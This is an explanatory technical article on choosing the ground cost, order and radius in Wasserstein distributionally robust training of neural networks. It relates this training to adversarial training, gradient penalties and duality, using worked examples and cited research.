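# Choosing the transport cost and radius in Wasserstein distributionally robust training of neural networks

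## What are the ground cost and the radius, and why must someone choose them?

Wasserstein distributionally robust training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, to the worst data distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. It comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which studies decisions under uncertainty when even the probabilities are uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines the field's central object, the ambiguity set, as a family of distributions consistent with the available information. Here the ambiguity set contains every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training sample, and that maximum distance is called the radius. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving data points, so it depends on a ground cost,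 which specifies the effort of moving a single point. The data don't supply the ground cost or the radius, so someone has to choose both, and these choices determine which changes in its inputs the network learns to withstand.

### Ordinary and adversarial training

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the network parameters θ with the smallest average loss on the sample:

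$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

For an image classifier, $x_i$ is the list of pixel values of the i-th image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. A network with a low loss can still misclassify images that differ imperceptibly from ones it gets right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example. The classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed its pixel values by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures, reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, look the same to a human viewer.

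Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect of small adversarial changes using a linear model with d inputs and weights of average size m. If every input shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by ε·m·d. An image has thousands of inputs, so the small contributions add up. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its contributions mostly cancel, which is also why training on noisy images is a poor defence. In their experiments on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Adding random noise of size ε to every pixel during training left the error at 86.2%, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

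Per-example adversarial training generalises that last step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a min-max problem, which for a finite sample reads:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_r \le \varepsilon} L(\theta; x_i', y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. The subscript r specifies the norm used to measure a change to an image. For r = ∞ this is the largest change to any pixel value, and for r = 2 it is the Euclidean length of the change. The adversary can change each image by at most ε, and changing one image by less does not allow a larger change to another.

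Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step for the l∞ norm:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta; x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and after each one it moves the image back into the allowed region if it has left. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this to suggest that no attack using only gradients is likely to do much better, though they grant that isolated points with higher loss may exist. Training then changes little. Each step perturbs a batch of images, computes the gradient in θ at the perturbed images, and updates θ.

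### The Wasserstein ball

A distributional adversary has one allowance for the whole dataset instead of one per image. Defining that allowance precisely requires a distance between distributions. The training distribution $\hat P$ puts mass 1/n on each of the n labelled examples z = (x, y). A coupling π of $\hat P$ and another distribution Q is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z follows $\hat P$ and z′ follows Q. It describes one way to move the mass of $\hat P$ to form Q. If both distributions have finitely many points, π is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the mass moved from point i of $\hat P$ to point j of Q. The rows sum to the masses of $\hat P$ and the columns to the masses of Q.

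The ground cost sets the price of each shipment. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use the form that is common for classifiers:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x-x'\|_r + \infty\cdot \mathbf{1}[y\neq y']$$

The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest plan, with each movement raised to the power p before averaging and the p-th root taken at the end:

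$$W_p(\hat P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty$$

For p = ∞, the Wasserstein distance uses the longest distance that any mass travels instead of the average, under the plan that minimizes this longest distance. Suppose a dataset has 100 well-separated images and the adversary moves one of them by a distance of 1. The distance between the old and new datasets is 0.01 for p = 1, 0.1 for p = 2 and 1 for p = ∞.

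The Wasserstein ball $B_\delta(\hat P)$ contains every Q with $W_p(\hat P,Q)\le\delta$, and the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in B_\delta(\hat P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

At p = ∞ this coincides with per-example training at ε = δ.

The infinite cost of changing a label reflects the threat that most authors have in mind, in which someone tampers with a picture on its way to the classifier. A slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so its label should stay the same. If the cost were finite, the adversary could leave a picture untouched and change its label instead, and the network would then train on wrong labels. Because moving any mass between classes costs infinitely much, every distribution in the ball keeps the class proportions of the training set. The method therefore does not protect against a change in how common each class is, or against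 mislabelled training data. Bai and colleagues add that regression, where the label is continuous, would call for a different cost.

### How the idea reached neural networks

Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Such an ambiguity set contains every distribution with that mean and variance, including some that ample data would rule out. Later authors therefore turned to balls centred on the observed sample, with a size the user can adjust. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, proved performance guarantees on unseen data for Wasserstein balls. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, extended the theory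 to every order p ≥ 1 and described the form of the worst-case distribution.

Two groups working in parallel brought the approach to neural networks in 2017. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) showed that per-example adversarial training is a special case of the Wasserstein problem and gave an algorithm that keeps the radius as a hard limit. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) replaced the limit with a penalty λ per unit of transport cost, which made training practical for smooth networks and weak adversaries. It also defined the radius ρ on squared distances without taking the square root, so ρ = δ². A ρ of 0.04 is therefore a δ of 0.2, a difference that readers must account for when comparing radii across papers. *Brenier Meets Adversarial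 Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) studies the penalised version when λ is low enough to make the adversary strong, where the guarantees of Sinha and colleagues no longer hold.

### Why a Wasserstein ball and not another kind

The obvious alternative to a Wasserstein ball is a ball in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same point. This divergence is infinite if Q puts mass on a point where the training sample has none, so a Kullback-Leibler ball around a training set contains only reweighted copies of that set. The adversary can give hard images more weight, but it cannot create adversarial examples because that requires changing pixels. *Ambiguity set and learning via Bregman and Wasserstein* (2017) describes a statistical consequence of the same limitation. If the true distribution is continuous, it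 lies outside every Kullback-Leibler ball around a finite sample, whereas a Wasserstein ball contains both continuous and discrete distributions.

Gao and Kleywegt point out a second defect, which is that the Kullback-Leibler divergence ignores how close values are to each other. In their example, a poor camera has recorded a low-contrast version of a scene, and one wants a ball around the recorded grey-level histogram that includes the histogram of the true scene. The divergence between the two is 5.05. A picture too dark to make out has a divergence of only 2.33, so any ball large enough to include the true scene also includes the dark picture. The Wasserstein distances of order 1 are 30.7 for the true scene and 84.0 for the dark picture, so a Wasserstein ball can include the first without the second. The divergence compares the two histograms one grey level at a time, and its formula does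 not account for level 100 being close to level 101 and far from level 250. Some related divergences, such as Burg entropy, do let mass move to new points, but the amount that may move does not depend on how far away those points are.

The whole advantage therefore depends on the ground cost. If the cost is small between two images that differ greatly in ways that matter to the task, the ball will contain the wrong images.

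### Norm, order and radius

With label changes ruled out, the user must still choose the ground norm r, the order p, and either the radius δ or the penalty λ. Bai and colleagues describe r as controlling flexibility across the pixels of one image and p as controlling flexibility across images. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues instead distinguish the geometry, which encodes which shifts are plausible, from the radius, which controls their size.

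A value of δ has no meaning until the other choices are made. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and every value changes by 8/255. The image moves by 0.031 in the l∞ norm and by 1.74 in the l2 norm. Rescaling the pixel values to run from 0 to 255 would multiply both distances by 255. The penalty λ is even harder to interpret because, as Staib and Jegelka note, no closed formula gives the λ that corresponds to a desired radius. Anyone who trains with a penalty has to measure the achieved radius afterwards.

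The usual way of setting such a quantity in machine learning is to try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. That works only if the held-out score reflects the purpose of the exercise. Accuracy on unaltered images mostly falls as the adversary gets stronger, so a search on that score alone will tend to settle on a radius near zero. (There are exceptions: Goodfellow and colleagues saw the error on unaltered digits fall from 0.94% to 0.84% with adversarial training.)

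A radius can serve two different purposes, and the user must decide which one matters. The first is to cover sampling error. A training set is a finite sample from some true distribution P, and a network can fit accidents of that sample. If δ is large enough for the ball to contain P, the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on the loss under P. The guarantees of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn serve this purpose, and a radius chosen for it can shrink towards zero as data accumulate. The second purpose is to withstand an attacker who alters inputs after training. Here δ has to match what the attacker can do, for instance the largest change that a human would overlook, so collecting more data is no reason to reduce it.

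Staib and Jegelka account for both sampling error and attacks with a single radius. Suppose P lies within δ₁ of the training sample, and the attacker may move each new input by up to ε. Any distribution the attacker produces from P lies within ε of P, so by the triangle inequality it lies within δ₁ + ε of the sample. Training with δ = δ₁ + ε therefore covers both. But if the worst-case loss over so wide a ball stays high after training, the bound is correct but useless. Also, a δ from a formula for sampling error need not suit an attacker, or vice versa.

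### How researchers score robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that the network classifies correctly. Pointwise robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers run attacks and measure the share of examples still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed. Many published defences looked good only because their developers had tested them with inadequate attacks.

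*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which has become the standard remedy. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack called FAB that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Each attack runs on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and none needs tuning.

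Distributional robust accuracy is the counterpart of pointwise robust accuracy for a Wasserstein adversary of finite order. Bai and colleagues define it as the lowest accuracy under any distribution in the Wasserstein ball around the test data. When ε = δ and both adversaries use the same norm, it cannot exceed pointwise robust accuracy, because the Wasserstein adversary can make any perturbation the pointwise attacker can, and can also perturb some images by more than ε if it perturbs others by less.

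Most of the experiments use either MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, it limits perturbations to 8/255 in the l∞ norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm, which should be too small to change the true label. These scores measure pointwise robustness, and there is no ranking for distributional robustness.

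In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that, of the 98 networks on the l∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the most robust has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. The best ordinary network has 99.5% accuracy on clean images. The 98 networks average 53.44% under AutoAttack and 87.49% on clean images. On average, the robust networks are 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

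## What do the norm and the order of the distance let the adversary do?

The order p and the ground norm r both change what an adversary with a given radius can do. When p = ∞, the Wasserstein problem is the same as per-example adversarial training at ε = δ.

### Infinite order and per-example training

To see why the two problems coincide, take any distribution Q with $W_\infty(\hat P,Q)\le\delta$. Some transport plan then turns the training sample into Q without moving any mass further than δ. The mass 1/n that starts at image $x_i$ lands inside the ball of radius δ around $x_i$ and keeps its label, because changing a label costs infinitely much. Its average loss there cannot exceed the largest loss in the ball. The adversary can also reach that limit, by sending all the mass of each image to the worst point of its ball. Hence

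$$\sup_{W_\infty(\hat P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta;x,y)] \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_r\le\delta} L(\theta;x_i',y_i).$$

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) state this equality as a lemma in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*. The right-hand side is the inner problem that PGD training tries to solve.

One can reach the same adversary at a finite order by changing the ground cost:

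$$c_\varepsilon(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \|x-x'\|_r\le\varepsilon,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A transport plan now has zero cost if it moves all mass by at most ε, and infinite cost if it moves any mass further. The radius δ therefore no longer matters, and neither does the size of a positive penalty λ. The user chooses only ε, which is part of the cost function. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) study the penalised problem for an idealised learner that may use any classifier. They note that, with this cost, the problem has the same optimal value as per-example training, and the two problems share a robust classifier.

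The usual Wasserstein costs are softened versions of this one. Kim and Kwon consider the cost $(\|x-x'\|/\varepsilon)^p$. As p grows, it tends to 0 for distances below ε and to infinity for distances above ε. At p = 2, the cost is 0.25 for moving an image by ε/2 and 4 for moving it by 2ε. At p = 20, these costs are about one millionth and one million.

The hard threshold has a statistical drawback, because an arbitrarily small change in the data can halve the robust error. Kim and Kwon show this with three training examples, one per class, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They measure distance in the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and set ε = 1. The adversary can move all three examples to the origin, where a classifier can only guess, so even the best classifier has an error of 2/3. If the third example starts at (−1 − 1/n, 0) instead, the adversary can no longer move it to the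 same point as either of the others, and the error drops to 1/3 however large n is. Kim and Kwon therefore prove their statistical results for smoother costs, including $(\|x-x'\|/\varepsilon)^p$ with finite p > 1.

### Why a lower order makes the adversary stronger

For any transport plan, the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distances grows with p and never exceeds the longest distance. Therefore $W_p\le W_{p'}$ whenever p ≤ p′. As García Trillos and García Trillos (2021) point out in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, this means that a distribution within δ of the sample at order p′ is also within δ at every lower order. For the same radius, the ball of order 1 contains the ball of order 2, which contains the ball of order ∞, so the adversary at p = ∞, used in per-example training, is the weakest.

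Staib and Jegelka prove that if the adversary in per-example training moves no image by more than ε, the perturbed dataset lies in the ball of order p and radius ε, because the average p-th power of the movements is at most $\varepsilon^p$.

The reverse fails because a finite order limits only a total. Staib and Jegelka show that the worst distribution in the ball is, up to a small error, a set of n perturbed images that satisfies

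$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i'-x_i\|_r^p\le\delta^p.$$

The small error arises because the true worst case may split one image's probability mass between two places. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance and no image moves further than D, the split adds at most KD/n to the average loss, which is negligible when the training set size n is large.

Under this constraint, the adversary can move a single image by up to $n^{1/p}\delta$ if it leaves all the others unchanged. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, and with pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in the l∞ norm. With δ = 8/255, the usual per-example budget, the adversary can move a single image by at most 0.47 at p = 4. At p = 2 it can replace 49 images with arbitrary ones, and at p = 1 it can replace 1,568, about 3% of the training set.

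Those replacements weaken the case for an infinite transport cost on label changes, which assumes that a slightly altered panda is still a panda. An adversary of order 1 or 2 can use its transport budget to move a few panda images the full distance to gibbon images while keeping the label "panda". The network then trains on what amounts to mislabelled data, although at p = 2 and this radius this affects only about 0.1% of the data.

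The loss also limits how small the order p can be. Gao and colleagues point out that if the loss grows faster than the p-th power of distance, the worst-case loss over the ball is infinite at every radius. Squared error on unbounded inputs, for example, rules out p = 1. Images have bounded pixel values, so image classifiers don't face this problem.

### A worked example with four images

Suppose a network correctly classifies four images whose distances to the nearest input it gets wrong are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The adversary can make the network misclassify an image by moving it that far. Let δ = 2.

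In this example, the radius is 2 and four correctly classified images lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from the decision boundary. At p = ∞ each image may move by at most 2, so the first two flip and accuracy falls to 50%. At p = 2 the average squared distance moved may be at most 4, so the four squared distances may sum to 16. Flipping the first three images uses 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Flipping the fourth would use 36, so the remaining 2 lets the adversary move only 2/36 of that image's mass across the boundary. At p = 1 the unsquared distances may sum to 8. Flipping the first three images uses 6, and the remaining 2 is enough to move a third of the fourth image's mass across.

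| Order p | Limit on the movements d | What flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sum of d at most 8 | three images and 1/3 of the fourth | 16.7% |
| 2 | sum of d² at most 16 | three images and 2/36 of the fourth | 23.6% |
| 4 | sum of d⁴ at most 64 | two images and 47/81 of the third | 35.5% |
| 10 | sum of d¹⁰ at most 4,096 | two images and about 5% of the third | 48.7% |
| ∞ | each d at most 2 | two images | 50% |

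The adversary does best by flipping images in order of transport cost, lowest first. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) show in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* that the worst-case error is the solution of a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity and may include only part of the last item. Each image is an item, and its weight is the transport cost of flipping it. Their result holds for general transport costs, including both plain and squared distances.

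The adversary's strength at a given radius depends heavily on the order, so a radius chosen for one order does not suit another. In this example, accuracy falls to 50% at δ = 0.75 for p = 1, at δ = 1.12 for p = 2 and at δ = 2 for p = ∞. Switching from per-example training (p = ∞) to p = 2 without changing the radius therefore makes the adversary much stronger.

The difference is clearest at small radii. With δ = 0.1, the per-example adversary flips no predictions, since every image is at least 1 away from an error. The adversary of order 1 can combine the four images' budgets and use the total of 0.4 on the nearest one, which lowers accuracy to 90%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright find that, in general, the worst-case error at order 1 and a small enough radius is the share of examples already misclassified plus δ/η, where η is the distance from an error to the nearest correctly classified example.

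This affects which classifier training selects. To reduce δ/η the learner has to increase η, so among the classifiers with the fewest training errors, the best one keeps its most exposed example as far from an error as possible. Per-example training with a small ε gives no such incentive, because every classifier that keeps all examples at least ε from an error scores zero, and the algorithm determines which of them the user gets. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that at larger radii, order 1 leads to the classifier with the largest average distance from an error among the most vulnerable share of the data, where that share equals the worst-case error. In the four-image example with δ = 2, the share is five sixths, and those images lie 2.4 from an error on average. These results concern the error rate, but networks train on smoother losses such as cross-entropy, for which another tool is available.

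### The first-order formula

For a fixed network, let V(δ) be the worst-case average loss over the ball of radius δ, so that V(0) is the ordinary training loss. The slope of V at zero has a simple formula, although V(δ) has none for a large network. Let $g_i=\nabla_x L(\theta;x_i,y_i)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of image i. If the adversary moves image i by a small vector $\Delta_i$, the loss rises by about $\langle g_i,\Delta_i\rangle$. The adversary chooses the $\Delta_i$ to make the average rise as large as the radius allows.

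It can first choose the best direction for each image. Among all movements of length 1 in the ground norm, the largest possible rise is by definition the dual norm of the gradient:

$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|v\|_r\le1}\langle g,v\rangle.$$

A movement of length $a_i$ therefore raises the loss by $a_i\|g_i\|_*$. What remains is to divide the lengths among the images, subject to an average $a_i^p$ of at most $\delta^p$. Hölder's inequality gives the answer, with q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1:

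$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q}+o(\delta).$$

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, proved this formula for orders strictly between 1 and ∞. Bai and colleagues carried it over to neural networks, including the case p = ∞ and the l∞ ground norm. The worst-case movement has length

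$$a_i=\delta\,\big(\|g_i\|_*/\Upsilon\big)^{q-1},$$

where Υ is the factor that multiplies δ in the formula for V(δ). The exponent q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1), so it is zero at p = ∞ and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The order p thus decides how the penalty combines the gradients of different images. Suppose two images have gradients of size 1 and 3 in the dual norm, and δ = 0.1:

| Order p | Penalty | Movement of each image | Rise in average loss |
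|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | mean gradient size | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | root mean square of the sizes | 0.045 and 0.134 | 0.224 |
| close to 1 | close to the largest size | almost 0 and almost 0.2 | almost 0.300 |

A low order concentrates the penalty on the images where the loss is steepest, while p = ∞ gives every image equal weight. Staib and Jegelka saw the same pattern when they trained networks on MNIST with an l∞ ground norm, a radius of 0.1 and orders 2, 3, 4 and 7. As the order rose, the distances that the adversary moved the images clustered around 0.1, the value that per-example training imposes on every image.

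The ground norm determines how the penalty combines the pixels of one image. The dual of the l∞ norm is the l1 norm, so an l∞ adversary leads to a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels, and its best move shifts every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Bai and colleagues note that when p = ∞ as well, this move is exactly the fast gradient sign method, and repeating it in small steps gives PGD. Goodfellow's explanation of adversarial examples, in which the output rises by ε·m·d, is the same calculation for a linear model, because m·d is the l1 norm of the weights. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the best l2 move follows the gradient itself, so more sensitive pixels change more. The dual of the l1 norm is the l∞ norm, so an l1 adversary changes only the most sensitive pixel value.

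Linear regression shows what this does to a fitted model. Bartl and colleagues recall an exact result for squared error at order 2, with an infinite price on changing the outcome y. If a is the vector of coefficients and 1/r + 1/s = 1,

$$\sup_{Q\in B_\delta(\hat P)}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(y-\langle a,x\rangle)^2\big]=\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[(y-\langle a,x\rangle)^2\big]}+\delta\,\|a\|_s\Big)^2.$$

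An l2 ground norm gives a close relative of ridge regression, and an l∞ ground norm gives the square-root LASSO, both standard methods for preventing overfitting. Bartl and colleagues calculated that, for a small radius and uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs, the l2 norm shrinks all the coefficients by the same percentage, while the l∞ norm moves each one towards zero by the same amount. With the l∞ norm, the coefficients of weak inputs therefore reach zero first.

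At p = 1, the gradients at the training examples are no longer enough to determine the worst-case loss. For linear classifiers with weights β and a loss whose slope is at most K, Gao and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus $\delta K\|\beta\|_*$. For logistic loss K is 1, and the penalty doesn't depend on how confidently the classifier labels the training examples. A formula based on local gradients would give a much smaller penalty for a confident classifier, because the gradient at a confidently classified example is almost zero. The adversary can still raise the loss by moving a tiny share of the mass a very long way, to where the loss rises at nearly its full slope.

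For comparison, Bartl and colleagues quote the slope for a Kullback-Leibler ball, which depends on the variance of the loss across examples and not on its gradient. A Kullback-Leibler adversary can only reweight examples, so it raises the average loss when some examples have a higher loss than others, whereas a Wasserstein adversary raises it when the loss changes quickly near the examples.

### Robust training as a gradient penalty

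If the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus δ times a gradient norm, one can minimise that sum and skip the search for adversarial examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[L]+\delta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\|\nabla_xL\|_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q}.$$

García Trillos and García Trillos prove that, for orders from 2 to ∞ and losses with bounded second derivatives, this objective differs from the true worst-case loss by at most a constant times δ². The constant does not depend on the parameters, so a network that minimises one objective is within order δ² of the best possible value of the other.

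At p = ∞ the penalty is an average over images, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it and ordinary stochastic gradient descent applies. At p = 2 it is a root mean square over all the images, so a small batch gives a biased estimate. Researchers had penalised input gradients as in the p = ∞ case well before the link to Wasserstein balls. One of these older methods, double backpropagation, runs backpropagation once to find the gradient with respect to the input, and again to find how the size of that gradient depends on the parameters. García Trillos and García Trillos recover it as a member of the family of algorithms they derive.

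Bartl and colleagues show that when the radius is very small, re-optimising the parameters against the adversary gains nothing, to first order, over keeping a minimiser of the ordinary loss. If several parameter settings minimise that loss, the one with the smallest gradient norm has the lowest robust loss to first order. At such radii, robust training therefore helps mainly by choosing among settings with equal ordinary loss. This matters for large networks, which can often fit the same training data in many ways.

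### When the approximation holds

The condition on second derivatives limits how far the formula can understate the worst case. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds C, a movement $\Delta_i$ changes the loss by at most $\|g_i\|_*\|\Delta_i\|+\tfrac{C}{2}\|\Delta_i\|^2$. For p ≥ 2 the average squared movement is at most δ², so the formula understates the worst case by at most Cδ²/2. For p < 2 this argument fails because the average squared movement can exceed δ². At p = 1, an adversary that uses its whole budget to move one image produces an average squared movement of nδ².

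Many networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Their loss has kinks, so its second derivative cannot be bounded. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the loss changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. This is weaker than the smoothness that Sinha and colleagues require, although the gradient must still exist at the data points for the formula to make sense. Under this weaker assumption, the error term becomes o(δ), which does not specify how small δ has to be.

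A one-dimensional logistic classifier shows how badly the formula can fail. Suppose the loss is $\log(1+e^{-10x})$ and the only example is at x = 1, a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. The loss there is 0.000045 and the gradient has size 0.00045. At δ = 1.5 the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.0007, but the true value is 5.0 because the adversary moves the example across the boundary, where the loss climbs steeply. The formula uses the gradient at the data, where a confident network's loss is nearly flat. A low gradient penalty on such a network is therefore weak evidence of robustness at any radius that reaches the boundary.

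Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, worked out the next term. For an average loss in one dimension it is

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L''(x)\,T(x)^2\big],$$

where T is the first-order movement divided by δ. Curvature counts most at the examples that the adversary moves furthest. Where the loss curves upwards, as in the logistic example, the first-order formula is too low. Sauldubois proves the expansion under strict conditions. The loss must be smooth and, for a plain average, strongly concave in the input, its gradient must stay away from zero, and the data distribution must have no point masses. A finite training set consists entirely of point masses, and the logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex, so for neural networks the second-order term is a guide to the direction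 of the error and not a correction one can rely on.

Bai and colleagues (2023) illustrate the first-order formula on two CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The radii go up to 10/255 for p = r = ∞ and up to 10/16 for p = r = 2, so they include the leaderboard's budgets of 8/255 and 0.5. Both networks had already been trained for robustness, which tends to flatten the loss around the data, so an ordinary network would probably depart from the formula's straight line at a smaller radius.

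### Comparing l2 and l∞ budgets

For any change v to an image with d pixel values,

$$\|v\|_\infty\le\|v\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|v\|_\infty.$$

The same inequalities hold for every movement in a transport plan, so they also hold between the Wasserstein distances built on the two norms, at any order. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 length of 1.74, about three and a half times the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

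Neither ball contains the other, so the l∞ adversary is not strictly stronger than the l2 adversary. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets the adversary change one pixel value by 0.5, which is half the range and 16 times the l∞ limit, or change 254 values, about 8% of the image, by 8/255 each. If it spreads the budget evenly over the whole image, it can change each value by only 2.3/255, whereas the l∞ adversary can change every value by 8/255.

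To first order, the l∞ adversary raises the loss on an image by about (8/255)·‖g‖₁ and the l2 adversary by about 0.5·‖g‖₂, so which does more damage depends on how the network's gradient is spread across the pixel values. The two increases are equal when ‖g‖₁ is about 16 times ‖g‖₂, as happens when 254 pixel values share the gradient equally and the rest have none. The l∞ adversary raises the loss 3.5 times as much as the l2 adversary if the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, while the l2 adversary raises it 16 times as much if the gradient is concentrated on one value.

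For the same reason, a guarantee in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. A network that withstands every l2 change up to 0.5 also withstands every l∞ change up to 0.5/55.4, or 2.3/255, but this guarantee does not extend to 8/255. Covering the whole l∞ ball of radius 8/255 would require training with an l2 radius of 1.74, which also admits changes far more visible than any in the l∞ ball. Training in the norm that describes the threat is usually better than training in another and converting.

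### Forbidding changes outside a region

Some attackers can alter only part of the input. Kim and Kwon mention stickers that fool stop-sign recognition and patterned eyeglasses that defeat face recognition. Sinha and colleagues note that a Wasserstein cost can express such limits by charging an infinite price for any change outside a chosen region R:

$$c(x,x')=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\|_r & \text{if } x \text{ and } x' \text{ agree outside } R,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

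This is the same device that fixes the labels, applied to pixels. The theorem of Bartl and colleagues allows costs of this kind, and the first-order formula changes only in that the dual norm is taken over the gradient inside R. Training therefore doesn't penalize the network's sensitivity to pixels outside R, and it provides no protection against changes there.

The l2 length that an l∞ budget allows also depends on how much of the image the adversary can change. An 8-by-8 patch of a colour image has 192 pixel values, so an l∞ change of 8/255 confined to the patch has an l2 length of at most 0.43, compared with 1.74 for the full image. A sticker, however, can replace the pixels under it, which takes an l∞ change of up to 1. To model a sticker, the user would confine the changes to the patch but allow much larger ones there, and the first-order formula would be of little use for changes that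 large.

A fixed region suits a fixed camera or a known weak spot. If the attacker can place the sticker anywhere, the cost should be finite whenever all the changes fit inside a single patch anywhere in the image. The first-order penalty on each image then uses the patch with the largest gradient norm. Other costs fall between a uniform norm and an outright ban. They are higher for changes in some directions than in others, and researchers have fitted some of them to data.

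## How can a network be trained against a Wasserstein ball?

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so no algorithm can try them all. Duality replaces a search over all of them with a separate search around each training example, in which the adversary faces a penalty on distance instead of a limit. When the penalty is small, these searches are still hard if the model is a neural network, and most of the methods in this section try to work around that difficulty.

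### Duality

Fix a network and charge the adversary λ per unit of transport cost, where the cost is the distance moved to the power p. The most the adversary can gain from one example is

$$\varphi_\lambda(\theta;x,y)=\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta;x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|_r^p\big\}.$$

Sinha and colleagues call this the robust surrogate of the loss. For continuous losses and costs they prove two equalities:

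$$\sup_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\lambda W_p(\hat P,Q)^p\big\}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

$$\sup_{W_p(\hat P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(\theta;x_i,y_i)\Big\}.$$

In the penalised problem, the adversary chooses a transport plan that sends each example's mass to one or more destinations. It maximises the average loss at those destinations minus the average transport penalty. Each example can be moved independently of the others, so the best plan sends each one to the destination where its loss minus its penalty is largest.

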